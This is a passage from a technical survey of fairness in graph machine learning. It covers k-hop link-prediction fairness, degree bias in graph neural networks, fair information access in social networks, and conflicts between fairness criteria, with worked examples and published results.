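Neither measure depends on where in the network a suggestion falls. Among the six applicants, the mixed pairs two steps apart are Ana–Dan, Bea–Dan, Cleo–Emil and Cleo–Finn. All four include Cleo or Dan, who already have a mixed tie. A service that wants more mixed suggestions without losing much accuracy will probably choose these pairs, since people with a common contact are more likely to connect. Ana and Emil, who have no mixed ties, are three steps apart.

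Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, object to dyadic fairness for this reason and measure disparities separately at each distance k. Their definition has three steps:

1. For each person v and each group s, add up the model's scores for v with the members of s who are exactly k steps away. Divide by the number of people from any group at that distance. This is v's exposure to s.
2. Average the exposure over all members of v's group who have anyone at that distance.
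3. The k-hop gap is the largest difference between two groups in their average exposure to the same group s.

If every score is 1, the gap depends only on the structure of the network and is called structural bias. For the six applicants at one step, women make up an average of 89% of women's contacts and 11% of men's, so the structural bias is 0.78.

The parity gap provably combines the exposures at every distance into one number, so disparities at different distances can offset each other. On a network of 1,222 American political blogs, the EDITS method had a parity gap of 0.06 but a one-step gap of 0.77.

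However, equal exposure can discourage the suggestions that motivated the criterion. No woman among the six applicants is two steps from another woman, so women's exposure to women at that distance is always zero. To meet the criterion, men's exposure to women must also be zero, so the model must give all four mixed pairs a score of zero. At three steps, the criterion would likewise rule out introducing Ana to Emil. Larger networks are rarely this extreme. Like the bias score in *InFoRM*, the gap also shrinks if the model halves every score.

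Marey and colleagues reduce the gap at a chosen distance by adjusting the scores of pairs at that distance, with a penalty for large changes. For pairs one step apart, this lowered the gap on the blog network from 0.56 to 0.10 and left AUC at 0.89. That result has little practical value because these pairs are already connected, so the accuracy test does not use their scores and a contact service would never suggest them.

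Two steps is the distance at which services often find their suggestions. The table shows the results there, for whichever standard model gave the best results on each network:

| | Two-step gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.29 → 0.04 | 0.89 → 0.61 |
| Facebook | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Pokec | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| Citeseer (researchers) | 0.39 → 0.06 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Synthetic | 0.61 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.50 |

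The loss of predictive power from the correction ranges from none on Facebook to all of it on the synthetic network. On the blog network, the correction reduced the dyadic parity gap from 0.20 to 0.13 but raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.09 to 0.40.

Marey and colleagues also tried adding ties to the network before training. On the blog network, ties that reduced the structural bias at two steps also reduced it at one step but increased it at three.

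### Structural bias beyond homophily

Distance is one of many ways in which two groups can occupy different positions. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, collect 14 measures of such differences. For a property of individuals, such as degree, the measure is

(average in one group − average in the other) / average over everyone

Among the six applicants, women have an average of 2.33 ties and men 1.67, so the disparity in degree is (2.33 − 1.67)/2 = 0.33. Other measures, such as assortativity (a standard measure of homophily), describe the whole network.

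The researchers generated artificial networks modelled on three real ones, to find out which differences affect fairness: political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific collaborations. They varied the relative size of the groups and the strength of homophily to produce 1,024 networks of each kind. Three standard models then recommended ten new contacts to each person. Together, the 14 measures explained more than 90% of the variation in dyadic parity and equal opportunity gaps. Assortativity, which measures homophily, explained 81% to 97% as much on its own, so it is still by far the most useful single measure.

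In a second test, on 256 networks of each kind, Marey and colleagues examined whether the other measures matter once assortativity is taken into account. They removed the part of each result that assortativity could predict and looked for correlations in what remained. Three measures were consistently related to the parity gap: differences in how degrees are distributed, in how mixed people's neighbourhoods are, and in how information flows between groups. The direction of their relation to equal opportunity varied with the model and the kind of network.

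These correlations are weaker evidence than the number of networks suggests. Within each kind of network, the researchers deliberately varied only group size and homophily. Controlling for assortativity still leaves group size free to vary, and their results show that group size strongly affects the mix of people's neighbourhoods. Some of the apparent effect of structure could therefore come from having a small minority.

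The same fairness method did well on one kind of network and badly on another. On the blog networks, where links between the two political sides are rare, MORAL improved both accuracy and parity by training a separate predictor for those links. FLIP, the method that accompanied the modularity criterion, also improved both. On the collaboration networks, MORAL lost accuracy because each of its predictors was trained on only some of the links. DeBayes, which corrects for differences in how many ties people have, was the only method that improved both parity and equal opportunity there.

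## Fairness across positions in the network

Fairness criteria for link prediction usually depend on people's group membership, but two other criteria use only the network. Degree fairness requires a model to work as well for people with few ties as for people with many. Equal access to information requires useful news, such as a job opening, to have a similar chance of reaching everyone.

### Why models make more errors about people with few ties

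A graph neural network gets part of its information about a person from their neighbours, so it has less information about people with few neighbours. Suppose a model sorts people into two classes by following the majority of their neighbours, and each neighbour has a 70% chance of being in the same class as the person. The model is right 70% of the time for people with one neighbour, 78% for people with three and 90% for people with nine. If neighbours matched only half the time, accuracy would be 50% for everyone, however many neighbours they had. The disadvantage of having few ties therefore depends on homophily, which here means how often neighbours share a class.

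In *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, Hoang, Jeon and Lee (2025) explain degree bias in a similar way. They argue that nodes with few ties get too little information from relevant nodes, and that the number of neighbours is only part of the problem. Nodes with many ties can get too much information, which tends to make their representations hard to tell apart.

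In *RawlsGCN*, Kang and colleagues find another cause in how the model learns. They study the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of graph neural network. A GCN first adds a tie from each person to themselves, and then gives the tie between persons i and j the weight

1 / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1))

where d is a person's degree. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. Kang and colleagues prove that this direction is a sum of one contribution per person, each multiplied by the total weight of that person's ties. For the six loan applicants of the first section, the totals are:

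| | Ties | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Emil, Finn | 1 | 0.85 |
| Ana, Bea | 2 | 0.96 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1.08 |
| Dan | 3 | 1.21 |

Dan therefore counts 1.4 times as much as Emil in training. Dan also counts more than Cleo, who has the same number of ties, because two of Dan's neighbours have no other ties.

### Measuring and correcting the gap

Kang and colleagues measure degree fairness by the model's loss, here the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They average the loss over all nodes with the same degree k, and define

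bias = variance over all degrees k of the average loss at degree k

Suppose the average loss is 0.9 for applicants with one tie, 0.6 for those with two and 0.3 for those with three. The mean of these three averages is 0.6, so the bias is (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06.

Their correction gives everyone the same total weight:

1. Calculate the weights of all ties, as above, and arrange them in a matrix with one row and one column per person.
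2. Divide each column by its sum.
3. Divide each row by its new sum, which makes the column sums slightly wrong again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every row and every column adds up to 1. Kang and colleagues prove that this always works for a GCN's matrix.
5. Train the model with the new weights.

In the new matrix, Emil's own features have a weight of 0.67 and Dan's have a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.50 and 0.35 before. A variant of the method uses the new weights only to calculate the training adjustments and keeps the old ones for predictions. The tests covered six networks:

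| | GCN: accuracy, bias | New weights throughout | New weights in training adjustments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 80.1%, 0.392 | 77.0%, 0.105 | 79.3%, 0.232 |
| Citeseer | 68.6%, 0.353 | 69.3%, 0.196 | 68.8%, 0.283 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.3%, 0.075 | 92.5%, 0.043 | 92.7%, 0.058 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 94.0%, 0.023 | 94.1%, 0.016 | 94.2%, 0.021 |
| Amazon-Computers | 64.8%, 0.353 | 80.2%, 0.121 | 74.2%, 0.195 |
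| Amazon-Photo | 79.6%, 0.646 | 88.6%, 0.071 | 83.7%, 0.186 |

Both versions reduced the bias on all the networks, and training took no longer than for an ordinary GCN. But some bias remained on every network, as one would expect if part of the problem is a lack of information, since giving Emil more weight in training does not give him more neighbours. The bias was smallest to begin with on the two Coauthor networks, the only ones in which the nodes are people.

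The large accuracy gains on the Amazon networks are probably due in part to a weak baseline. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Structural Fairness in Graph Contrastive Learning*, also tested an ordinary GCN on these networks, with a somewhat different setup. Their GCN correctly classified 89% of the nodes in Computers and 94% in Photo, more than either version of RawlsGCN.

The measure has two weaknesses. It counts every degree equally, so a single node with 400 ties can matter as much as 1,000 nodes with one tie each. It also gives good scores to models that are equally bad for everyone. If the loss in the example above rose to 0.9 for all six applicants, the bias would fall from 0.06 to 0. This is also a problem in practice. On Amazon-Photo, a competing method called DEMO-Net had a bias of 0.243, compared with 0.646 for the GCN, but it classified only 40% of the nodes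 correctly.

Kang and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. The change that raised everyone's loss to 0.9 would fail this principle because it helps nobody. Reporting the loss of the worst-off degree group would fit the principle better than reporting the variance.

### Other remedies

Wang and colleagues found that contrastive learning, a way to train a model without labels, can also narrow the accuracy gap between nodes with many ties and nodes with few. The program typically makes two randomly altered copies of a network and trains the model to represent each node similarly in both copies and differently from other nodes. In tests of two such methods, accuracy rose less steeply with degree than it did for a GCN, and nodes with few ties were classified more accurately. On the citation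 network Cora, overall accuracy was at most about half a point lower.

They explain the result by proving, for a one-layer model, that this training draws members of the same community together and moves different communities apart. Nodes with few ties then lie further from the boundaries between communities, where mistakes are most likely. Their method, GRADE, strengthens the effect by mixing the neighbours of a node that has few ties with those of a similar node, and by removing dissimilar neighbours from nodes with many ties.

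Hoang and colleagues object that many methods of this kind add or remove ties at random, which can connect a node to irrelevant ones or remove the few ties it has. Their method, DegFairGT, considers only pairs of nodes that have similar features and are within a few steps of each other. It gives each pair a priority of 1/√(d_i × d_j), where d_i and d_j are the number of ties each node has. The priority is 1 for two nodes with one tie each and 1/16 for two nodes with 16 ties each, so new ties go mainly to nodes that have few.

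These methods add ties only inside the model, so an employer who used one would not be creating real connections between people. A person whose prediction relied on an added tie could reasonably ask why information about a stranger affected it.

### The best-connected and least-connected fifths

The gap varies in a May 2026 benchmark of 12 methods on eight networks, all run without fairness correction. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy for the 20% of nodes with the most ties and the 20% with the fewest. The table gives the results for the graph attention network (GAT), a standard model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

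| | Most ties | Fewest ties | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 81.8% | 76.1% | +5.7 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 77.5% | 64.3% | +13.3 |
| PubMed (papers) | 80.5% | 76.4% | +4.1 |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 84.2% | 73.2% | +11.0 |
| ElecComp (products) | 85.8% | 64.3% | +21.5 |
| ElePhoto (products) | 80.1% | 75.3% | +4.8 |
| AmazonRatings (products) | 39.6% | 45.7% | −6.1 |
| Tolokers (online workers) | 72.1% | 83.4% | −11.3 |

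The size of the gap depended more on the network than on the method. On ElecComp, nine of the 12 methods had gaps between 19.8 and 21.5 points, and the smallest gap was 9.9. Methods that use ties but not features often had large gaps, such as 15.7 points for DeepWalk on PubMed. A different method had the smallest gap on each of Cora, PubMed, WikiCS and ElePhoto, and the newest models, which are meant to work across many networks, had no general advantage.

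The benchmark also suggests that training without labels does not always help. BGRL, a relative of the contrastive methods, had almost no gap on PubMed (−0.3), but its gaps on Cora (8.3) and Citeseer (18.0) were larger than GAT's. However, BGRL does not contrast different nodes, so this is not a direct test of Wang and colleagues' finding.

On AmazonRatings, all 12 methods were more accurate for products with few links. This may be because linked products often have different ratings, so extra neighbours add little information.

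The reversal on Tolokers, where the task is to predict which workers the platform has banned, probably reflects different ban rates. In all five runs, a model called GraphMAE got exactly 72.13% right for workers with many ties and 83.49% for workers with few. It would get these scores by predicting that nobody was banned if the true ban rates were about 28% and 17%. GAT's figures are nearly identical. If this explanation is right, the gap does not show that either model predicts bans better for poorly connected workers. Comparing true positive rates, as equal opportunity does, would avoid this problem.

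Tolokers is also the only one of the eight networks whose nodes are people. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how models treat people, though it is good evidence that models often do worse on nodes with few ties.

### Marginal nodes

The number of ties is a crude description of a person's position. Someone with ten friends in a remote village may be further from most people than someone with two friends in a capital city. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Nodes Matter*, therefore use two measures of how central a node is. Closeness centrality is

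(N − 1) / sum of the distances to all other nodes

where N is the number of nodes. The other measure is eigenvector centrality, which the friendship paradox research also used and which rewards well-connected neighbours. Among the six applicants, Cleo and Dan have a closeness of 5/7 = 0.71, Ana and Bea 5/10 = 0.50, and Emil and Finn 5/11 = 0.45. Ana has twice as many ties as Emil but is hardly any closer to the others.

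Han and colleagues measure unfairness by the correlation between a node's centrality and its probability of correct classification, and by the standard deviation of accuracy across bins of nodes grouped by centrality. In the two networks for which they show results by centrality, a GCN and a GAT were less accurate on nodes with low centrality. Their own model, SFairGNN, uses information from nodes several steps away to classify nodes below a chosen level of closeness centrality, and learns how much weight to give each. On the citation network CoraFull, the standard deviation was 0.16 for SFairGNN, 0.25 for the GCN and 0.29 for the GAT.

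### Access to information

Position can also matter when no model makes predictions about people. *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks* (Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues, 2019) studies who hears about things like job openings. It uses the independent cascade, a standard model in which some people, called seeds, start with a message. Each person who has the message gets one chance to pass it on to each contact, and succeeds with probability α. A person's information access is the probability that the message reaches them.

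Their example has four people, and messages travel only in the direction of the arrows:

```
Uma ---> Vic ---> Wes
          \
           ---> Xia
```

Suppose α is 0.2 and Uma hears about a job. The employer can also tell one other person directly.

| Seeds | Uma | Vic | Wes | Xia | Expected number reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.28 |
| Uma and Vic | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.40 |
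| Uma and Wes | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.24 |

Telling Vic would reach the most people, but it would widen the gap in average access between the pair Uma and Vic and the pair Wes and Xia from 0.56 to 0.80. Telling Wes would cut this gap to 0.08, although Xia would gain nothing.

Influence maximization means choosing seeds to reach the most people. Fish and colleagues propose maximin, which instead maximizes the lowest access probability. In this example, maximin also chooses Vic, because that raises the lowest probability from 0.04 to 0.20. The worst-off people gain, but the gap still grows. Fish and colleagues prove that a broad class of objectives, including maximin, can widen the gap in this way.

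They argue for maximin using a weaker property, which they call balance. An objective lacks balance if its best choice can help a better-off group and give a worse-off group nothing, even though the worse-off group could have gained without overtaking the better-off group. They prove that maximin is balanced and that total reach is not.

Despite this result, maximin can allow an employer to leave out a whole group. Suppose eight people with no ties to one another are split into two groups of four. Two members of group A already have the message, and the employer can tell two more people. Total reach is the same whichever two it picks, so an employer who cares only about reach could choose the rest of group A. Maximin also permits that choice, because somebody's probability of getting the message is zero in every case. It counts as balanced here only because it judges group B by its worst-off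 member, and two messages can't reach all four members. The employer would need a further rule for choosing between equally ranked options, such as helping as many of the worst-off as possible.

Maximin is also difficult to compute. Fish and colleagues prove that finding the best seeds, or even a close approximation, is NP-hard. The obvious method, adding the best seed one at a time, can fail badly. With nine people in a line and two seeds to place, it starts with the middle person, who is four steps from either end. No second seed can help both ends, so the lowest probability stays at α⁴. Seeds at the third and seventh positions would have raised it to α².

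A simpler method, Myopic, repeatedly gives the message to whoever is currently least likely to get it. It can also fail badly in theory, but it worked well in Fish and colleagues' experiments and weakened the link between people's access and their location in the network. Myopic is slow because it simulates the spread many times to estimate each person's probability of getting the message. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) proposes methods that reduce or avoid this simulation, and notes that the earlier evaluation covered only six networks.

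### What maximin costs in reach

The cost in total reach depends on the shape of the network. With one seed and α = 0.5, the six loan applicants give these results:

| Seed | Expected number reached | Lowest probability | Average for women | Average for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 3.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Dan | 3.13 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Total reach favours Cleo and maximin favours Dan, at a cost of about 4% of the people reached.

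Maximin can reduce total reach by much more than this. Suppose one person has 100 contacts with no other ties, and is also tied to the first of three people in a chain. Giving that person the message reaches about 52 people on average, and the last person in the chain has a 12.5% chance of hearing it. Maximin instead chooses the first person in the chain. The last person's chance rises to 25%, but each of the 100 contacts' chances falls from 50% to 25%, and total reach drops to 27. Few employers would accept that trade, and it is hard to see why fairness would demand it. Giving the message directly to one more person would solve the problem without this loss of reach.

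Fish and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone needs every message. A job advertisement should reach qualified people in the right area, so the person in the network least likely to receive it may have no use for it. An employer could apply maximin only to potential applicants, if it knew who they were.

### Access to everyone, measured by resistance

A single message starts from particular people, but people hear about different things from different contacts. *Reducing Access Disparities in Networks using Edge Augmentation* (2022) therefore describes each person by an access signature, which lists the probability that a message from each other person would reach them. With α = 0.5, Emil's signature is 0.5 for Dan, 0.25 each for Cleo and Finn, and 0.16 each for Ana and Bea. People with similar signatures tend to hear from the same parts of the network. The paper's remedy is to add ties,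 which also helps with future messages.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Curto and Oliver (2023), in *Structural Group Unfairness*, also treat everyone as a source, but they measure distance by effective resistance. If every tie were an electrical wire with a resistance of 1 ohm, the effective resistance between two people would be the resistance between their two points in the circuit. In terms of the graph Laplacian L from the section on individual fairness, it is

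R_uv = (e_u − e_v)′ L† (e_u − e_v)

where e_u is a list with a 1 for person u and 0 for everyone else, and L† is the pseudo-inverse of L. Unlike the length of the shortest path, this distance falls when there are alternative routes. Dan and Emil have only their direct tie, so their resistance is 1. Ana and Bea also have a route through Cleo, so theirs is 2/3.

A group's isolation is the average of its members' total resistance to everyone in the network. The totals are 6.33 for Cleo and Dan, 8.33 for Ana and Bea, and 10.33 for Emil and Finn, so isolation is 7.67 for the women and 9.00 for the men. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues define two further measures from the same resistances, group diameter and group control. In the real social networks they tested, women were the more disadvantaged group.

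Their algorithm, ERG-Link, adds ties one at a time to help the most disadvantaged group. In their experiments, it reduced the gap between groups and improved the position of every group. The second result is less surprising, because adding a wire to a circuit can never raise the resistance between any two points. A tie between Ana and Emil, for example, would lower isolation to 5.03 for the women and 6.12 for the men. The gap would shrink as a difference, from 1.33 to 1.09, but grow as a ratio, from 1.17 to 1.22. Finn's total would still be 8.55, higher than anyone else's.

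*Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks* (2025) likewise compares the access of an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, using a score that is closer to zero in a fairer network. It measures efficiency by the network's total resistance, since information spreads more easily when resistance is low. A new tie can then be judged by whether it improves fairness, efficiency or both. Adding ties differs in this respect from choosing seeds, where giving a message to one person means withholding it from another.

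Unlike the individual totals, these group measures require data on a personal attribute, in this case gender. An auditor could use the individual totals to find the most isolated people, whatever their gender.

### Position and gender

Neither fairness across positions nor fairness between groups guarantees the other. The model in the first section that was equally accurate at every degree made twice as many errors about women as about men. A model that is right only about Cleo and Dan is equally accurate for women and men, at one in three, but it is right about everyone with three ties and no one with fewer. In the seed example above, switching from Cleo to Dan helps the worst-off applicants, but it also turns a 42-point advantage for women into a 29-point advantage for men.

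Tolokers allows a comparison on real data, because Guo and colleagues also measured gaps between workers with different levels of education.

| | Gap in accuracy by degree | Gap in rates of predicted bans by education | Gap in true positive rates by education |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 11.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| BGRL | 6.5 | 9.7 | 13.3 |

GAT looks fairer by education and BGRL looks fairer by degree. But GAT seems to have predicted very few bans, and a model that predicts the same thing for everyone has no gap in rates between groups. BGRL ranked workers by risk more accurately, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.70 for GAT. These figures show that the two kinds of criterion can rank models differently, but not that improving one kind of fairness worsens the other.

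When one group has fewer ties, making a model equally accurate across levels of connection can also narrow the gap between groups. Suppose a model classifies 90% of well-connected people and 70% of others correctly, and 60% of men but only 30% of women are well connected. It then classifies 82% of men and 76% of women correctly. Closing the gap between well-connected people and others would also close the gender gap, without using data on gender. If the model also did worse on women than on men with the same number of ties, that part of the gap would remain.

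### Is it unfair to have few contacts?

The discrimination laws described in the second section do not protect people merely for having few contacts. Such people share no history of mistreatment, and many of them, such as a senior judge with no LinkedIn connections, are not disadvantaged. A low degree can also mean that someone has just joined, prefers to be left alone, or has friends who use a different website. A model that makes more mistakes about people with few contacts may simply have less evidence about them.

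Fish and colleagues reply that network position creates its own form of inequality, because people who hear about opportunities can use them to make better connections, while outsiders who never hear about them have little chance to become insiders. This argument applies even if the outsiders do not share a gender or ethnicity. Han and colleagues add that people from underprivileged communities are often at the edge of professional networks. Even someone who cares only about the traditional groups therefore has a reason to care about position, although measuring those groups directly would protect them more reliably.

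Fairness also depends on what is at stake. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* gives the example of a pandemic, when poorly connected people find it harder to get money, food and healthcare. A government that spreads news of emergency aid by word of mouth cannot excuse itself by saying that some citizens have few friends, though a company that advertises a concert the same way probably can. Ferrara extends the concern to places, with the example of a navigation system that improves traffic across a city but diverts customers from shops in some neighbourhoods.

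Whether a gap in prediction accuracy is unfair depends largely on how accurate the model would be if it ignored ties. Suppose a bank's old model used only income and repayment history, and its predictions were correct for 75% of applicants in both groups, the well connected and the poorly connected. A new model that uses ties is correct for 90% of well-connected applicants and 78% of the others. Predictions have improved for both groups, so the poorly connected have only a weak complaint. If the new model were correct for only 65% of them, the bank would have improved its predictions for some customers while making them worse for others, only because those others know fewer people. Comparing the two groups under the new model doesn't show whether either group is worse off than before, so an auditor should also compare each group's results with those of a model that ignores ties.

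An auditor cannot rely on the people affected to report the problem. As with the rejected conference papers, people with few ties are less likely to see others succeed, and someone who never hears about a job does not know there is anything to complain about.

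## Whether relational and group criteria can hold together

A company can pass one of the criteria in the previous sections and fail another even when the two are compatible. Two criteria conflict logically if no set of decisions satisfies both. If some set of decisions does satisfy both, but is less accurate or costs more money, the conflict is only a trade-off.

### Accepting everyone

A bank that approves every applicant satisfies four criteria at once:

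- demographic parity, because every group has an approval rate of 100%
- parity between relational groups, because the refusal rate is 0 whatever pattern defines the groups
- visibility parity, because an accepted person always counts as content
- the Laplacian criterion, because no two people have different outcomes, so the bias score is 0

These criteria are therefore compatible on every network. They conflict only when the bank also has another goal, such as avoiding loans to people who will default.

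Accuracy is the usual reason for a clash, but a shortage of places is enough. In the two-clique example, all 100 applicants were equally qualified and the bank had only 50 loans. An inequality measure called generalized entropy explains what happened there. As Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, point out, it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. One version is half the variance of people's benefits divided by the square of their mean. If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the total is 0.5 whoever gets the 50 loans. With a gap of g between the two approval rates, the parts are

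- between groups: g² / 2
- within groups: (1 − g²) / 2

Closing the gap between the groups moves all the inequality inside them, where nearly all the ties are, so the Laplacian score rose from 1 to about 1,250.

Some published models come close to accepting everyone. Ye, Lu and colleagues (*FairGSE*, 2025) examined fairness methods on Credit, a network of credit card customers. One, FairSIN, had a false positive rate of almost 100%, so it put nearly every customer in the same class. Its small gaps in parity and equal opportunity are therefore weak evidence of how well it treats anyone. Ye and colleagues' own model changes the weights of ties to balance the information that each group receives. It lowered false positive rates by 39% compared with leading fairness methods, with similar gaps. They also prove an upper limit on both gaps, but for two groups of equal size this limit is at least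 1.41, so it rules nothing out, because no gap can exceed 1.

Adding requirements can make it impossible to satisfy criteria that could otherwise be met together with some trade-off. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that requiring exact demographic parity can leave its optimization problem with no solution, and instead allows deviations from parity up to an adjustable tolerance.

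### Why some error-based criteria cannot hold together

Approving everyone also satisfies equalized odds, since the true and false positive rates are both 100% for every group. It does not satisfy equal precision, which requires that the same share of accepted people be qualified in every group. In the first section's bank, precision would be 40% for women and 60% for men, because those are the shares who would repay.

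In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that criteria of this kind usually exclude one another. Chouldechova's result follows from counting. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are qualified. Let t be its true positive rate, f its false positive rate and v its precision. The accepted people consist of a share pt of the group who are qualified and a share (1 − p)f who are not, so v = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). Rearranging gives

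f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If two groups have the same t and v but different base rates, they must have different f unless the decision-maker accepts no unqualified people or accepts no qualified people.

Kleinberg and colleagues' result concerns scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, in every group. Let a be the average score of a group's qualified members and b that of its unqualified members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

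pa + (1 − p)b = p, which means (1 − p)b = p(1 − a)

Two groups with the same a and b must then have the same base rate, unless a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Neither proof depends on what defines the groups, so both apply unchanged to relational groups. Suppose a company has 100 employees without a same-gender manager, of whom 20 are qualified for promotion, and 100 with one, of whom 50 are qualified. It considers two plans:

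| | Qualified, promoted | Unqualified, promoted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, without | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Plan 1, with | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Plan 2, without | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Plan 2, with | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Plan 1 equalizes precision but fails equalized odds. Plan 2 promotes 12 more unqualified people, which satisfies equalized odds but makes precision unequal. The company could pass both tests by promoting only qualified people at equal rates, such as 10 of the 20 and 25 of the 50. Any plan that promotes both qualified and unqualified people fails at least one test.

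The same company may not face this obstacle with gender. If each of the two groups is half women and half men, and the company treats the sexes alike within each group, then 35% of both women and men are qualified. Under Plan 1, all three rates are the same for women and men. An employer can also change relational base rates by reassigning managers, without making anyone more or less qualified.

The results rule out only exact equality. If 48% of one group and 50% of the other were qualified, a true positive rate and precision of 80% in both groups would give false positive rates of 18.5% and 20%, a difference many auditors would accept.

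### Equal rates in every cell

A stricter test might seem to settle the choice between gender and relational groups. Divide the employees into cells by both, such as women without a same-gender manager, and require the same promotion rate q in each cell. Both of the simpler parities follow:

1. A gender's promotion rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells, which are all q, so it is q.
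2. A relational group's promotion rate is also a weighted average of cells with rate q, so it is q too.

The converse fails. In company C, each employee again has one immediate manager:

| | No same-gender manager | Same-gender manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Men | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

Company A passed only the gender test, and company B passed only the relational one. Company C passes both, yet its cells have promotion rates of 20% and 60%. The rates differ by the manager's gender, which neither test covers. The company promotes 20% of the people who work for men, who are the women without a same-gender manager and the men with one, and 60% of those who work for women.

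Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Their remedy, subgroup fairness, sets one limit γ for every group in a large collection:

group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

Wrobel's 1997 search program, described in the section on relational groups, ranked groups by this product without the absolute value. In company C, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the people who work for men and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for each cell, so the broader pattern ranks higher. Kearns and colleagues wrote about individual attributes, but the collection can also consist of relational formulas.

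The same issue arises in link prediction, where predictions are about pairs of people. Dong and colleagues describe a strict version of parity that requires the average predicted probability of a link to be the same for every combination of groups. This implies dyadic parity, by the same averaging argument, but dyadic parity does not imply the strict version. In the earlier example, where pairs of men scored 0.9 and pairs of women 0.1, the dyadic gap was zero, but the largest difference between combinations was 0.8.

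*A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs* (2026) observes that most fairness methods for networks assume a single known sensitive attribute and ignore overlapping groups.

### How quickly the cells shrink

Each yes-or-no fact about a person's ties doubles the number of cells. The table starts with 1,024 employees divided by gender, on the assumption that each fact splits every cell in half. The margin of error is the 95% margin for a promotion rate of 30%, which is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n) for a cell of n people.

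| Facts about ties | Cells | Employees per cell | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 512 | ±4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 256 | ±6 points |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | ±11 points |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | ±22 points |
| 9 | 1,024 | 1 | no useful estimate |

With 64 cells, chance alone would probably produce one cell with at least nine promotions out of 16 and another with at most one. An auditor needs about 350 people in each cell, or more than 22,000 employees in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between promotion rates of 30% and 40%. Colleagues who share a manager provide less independent evidence, so the required sample is even larger.

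Cells in real data also vary in size. Suppose 90% of ties join people of the same gender and everyone has five contacts. Only about four of the 512 women would then have mostly male contacts, so homophily makes the women with the most unusual networks the hardest to study.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the same two reasons, exponential growth and sparse data, for not treating every intersection as a new attribute. Subgroup fairness handles sparse data by giving small groups little weight, so it can miss a large disparity in a small group. If the company promotes 30% of its staff overall and nobody in one of the 64 cells, that cell's product is 0.3/64, or about 0.005, and the company passes with γ = 0.01. An auditor who has a specific reason to worry about a small group should therefore test that group separately.

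### Methods that pursue both kinds of fairness

When cells are too small to compare, an auditor can compare similar individuals instead. Several methods for graph neural networks are meant to combine this individual comparison with fairness between groups, but they do not all use the same definition of group fairness.

Song, Dong and colleagues (2022) observe in *GUIDE* that methods such as *InFoRM* can treat similar people more consistently in one group than in another. They calculate an average Laplacian bias for each group and divide the larger by the smaller, so the ideal ratio is 1. Their model minimizes a weighted sum of prediction error, total bias and the disparity between groups.

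This ratio has little to do with demographic parity. If the bank in the two-clique example gives all 50 loans to one clique, the single tie between the cliques adds the same amount to both groups' bias, so the ratio is a perfect 1. Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) use a similar definition in *GRAPHGINI* and acknowledge that an employer could hire all the men and none of the women and still count as fair between groups.

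Sirohi and colleagues replace part of the GUIDE method with an approximation of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, and set the weights of the three aims automatically. Each entry below gives the AUC, total bias in thousands and ratio between groups from their 2024 results for a graph convolutional network. The groups are defined by age on Credit and Pokec-n and by race on Income.

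| | Credit | Income | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.68, 39.0, 1.32 | 0.77, 369, 1.29 | 0.77, 952, 6.90 |
| InFoRM | 0.68, 2.4, 1.46 | 0.78, 196, 1.36 | 0.77, 230, 6.62 |
| GUIDE | 0.68, 1.9, 1.00 | 0.73, 33, 1.00 | 0.73, 55, 1.11 |
| GraphGini | 0.68, 0.2, 1.00 | 0.73, 21, 1.00 | 0.74, 28, 1.00 |

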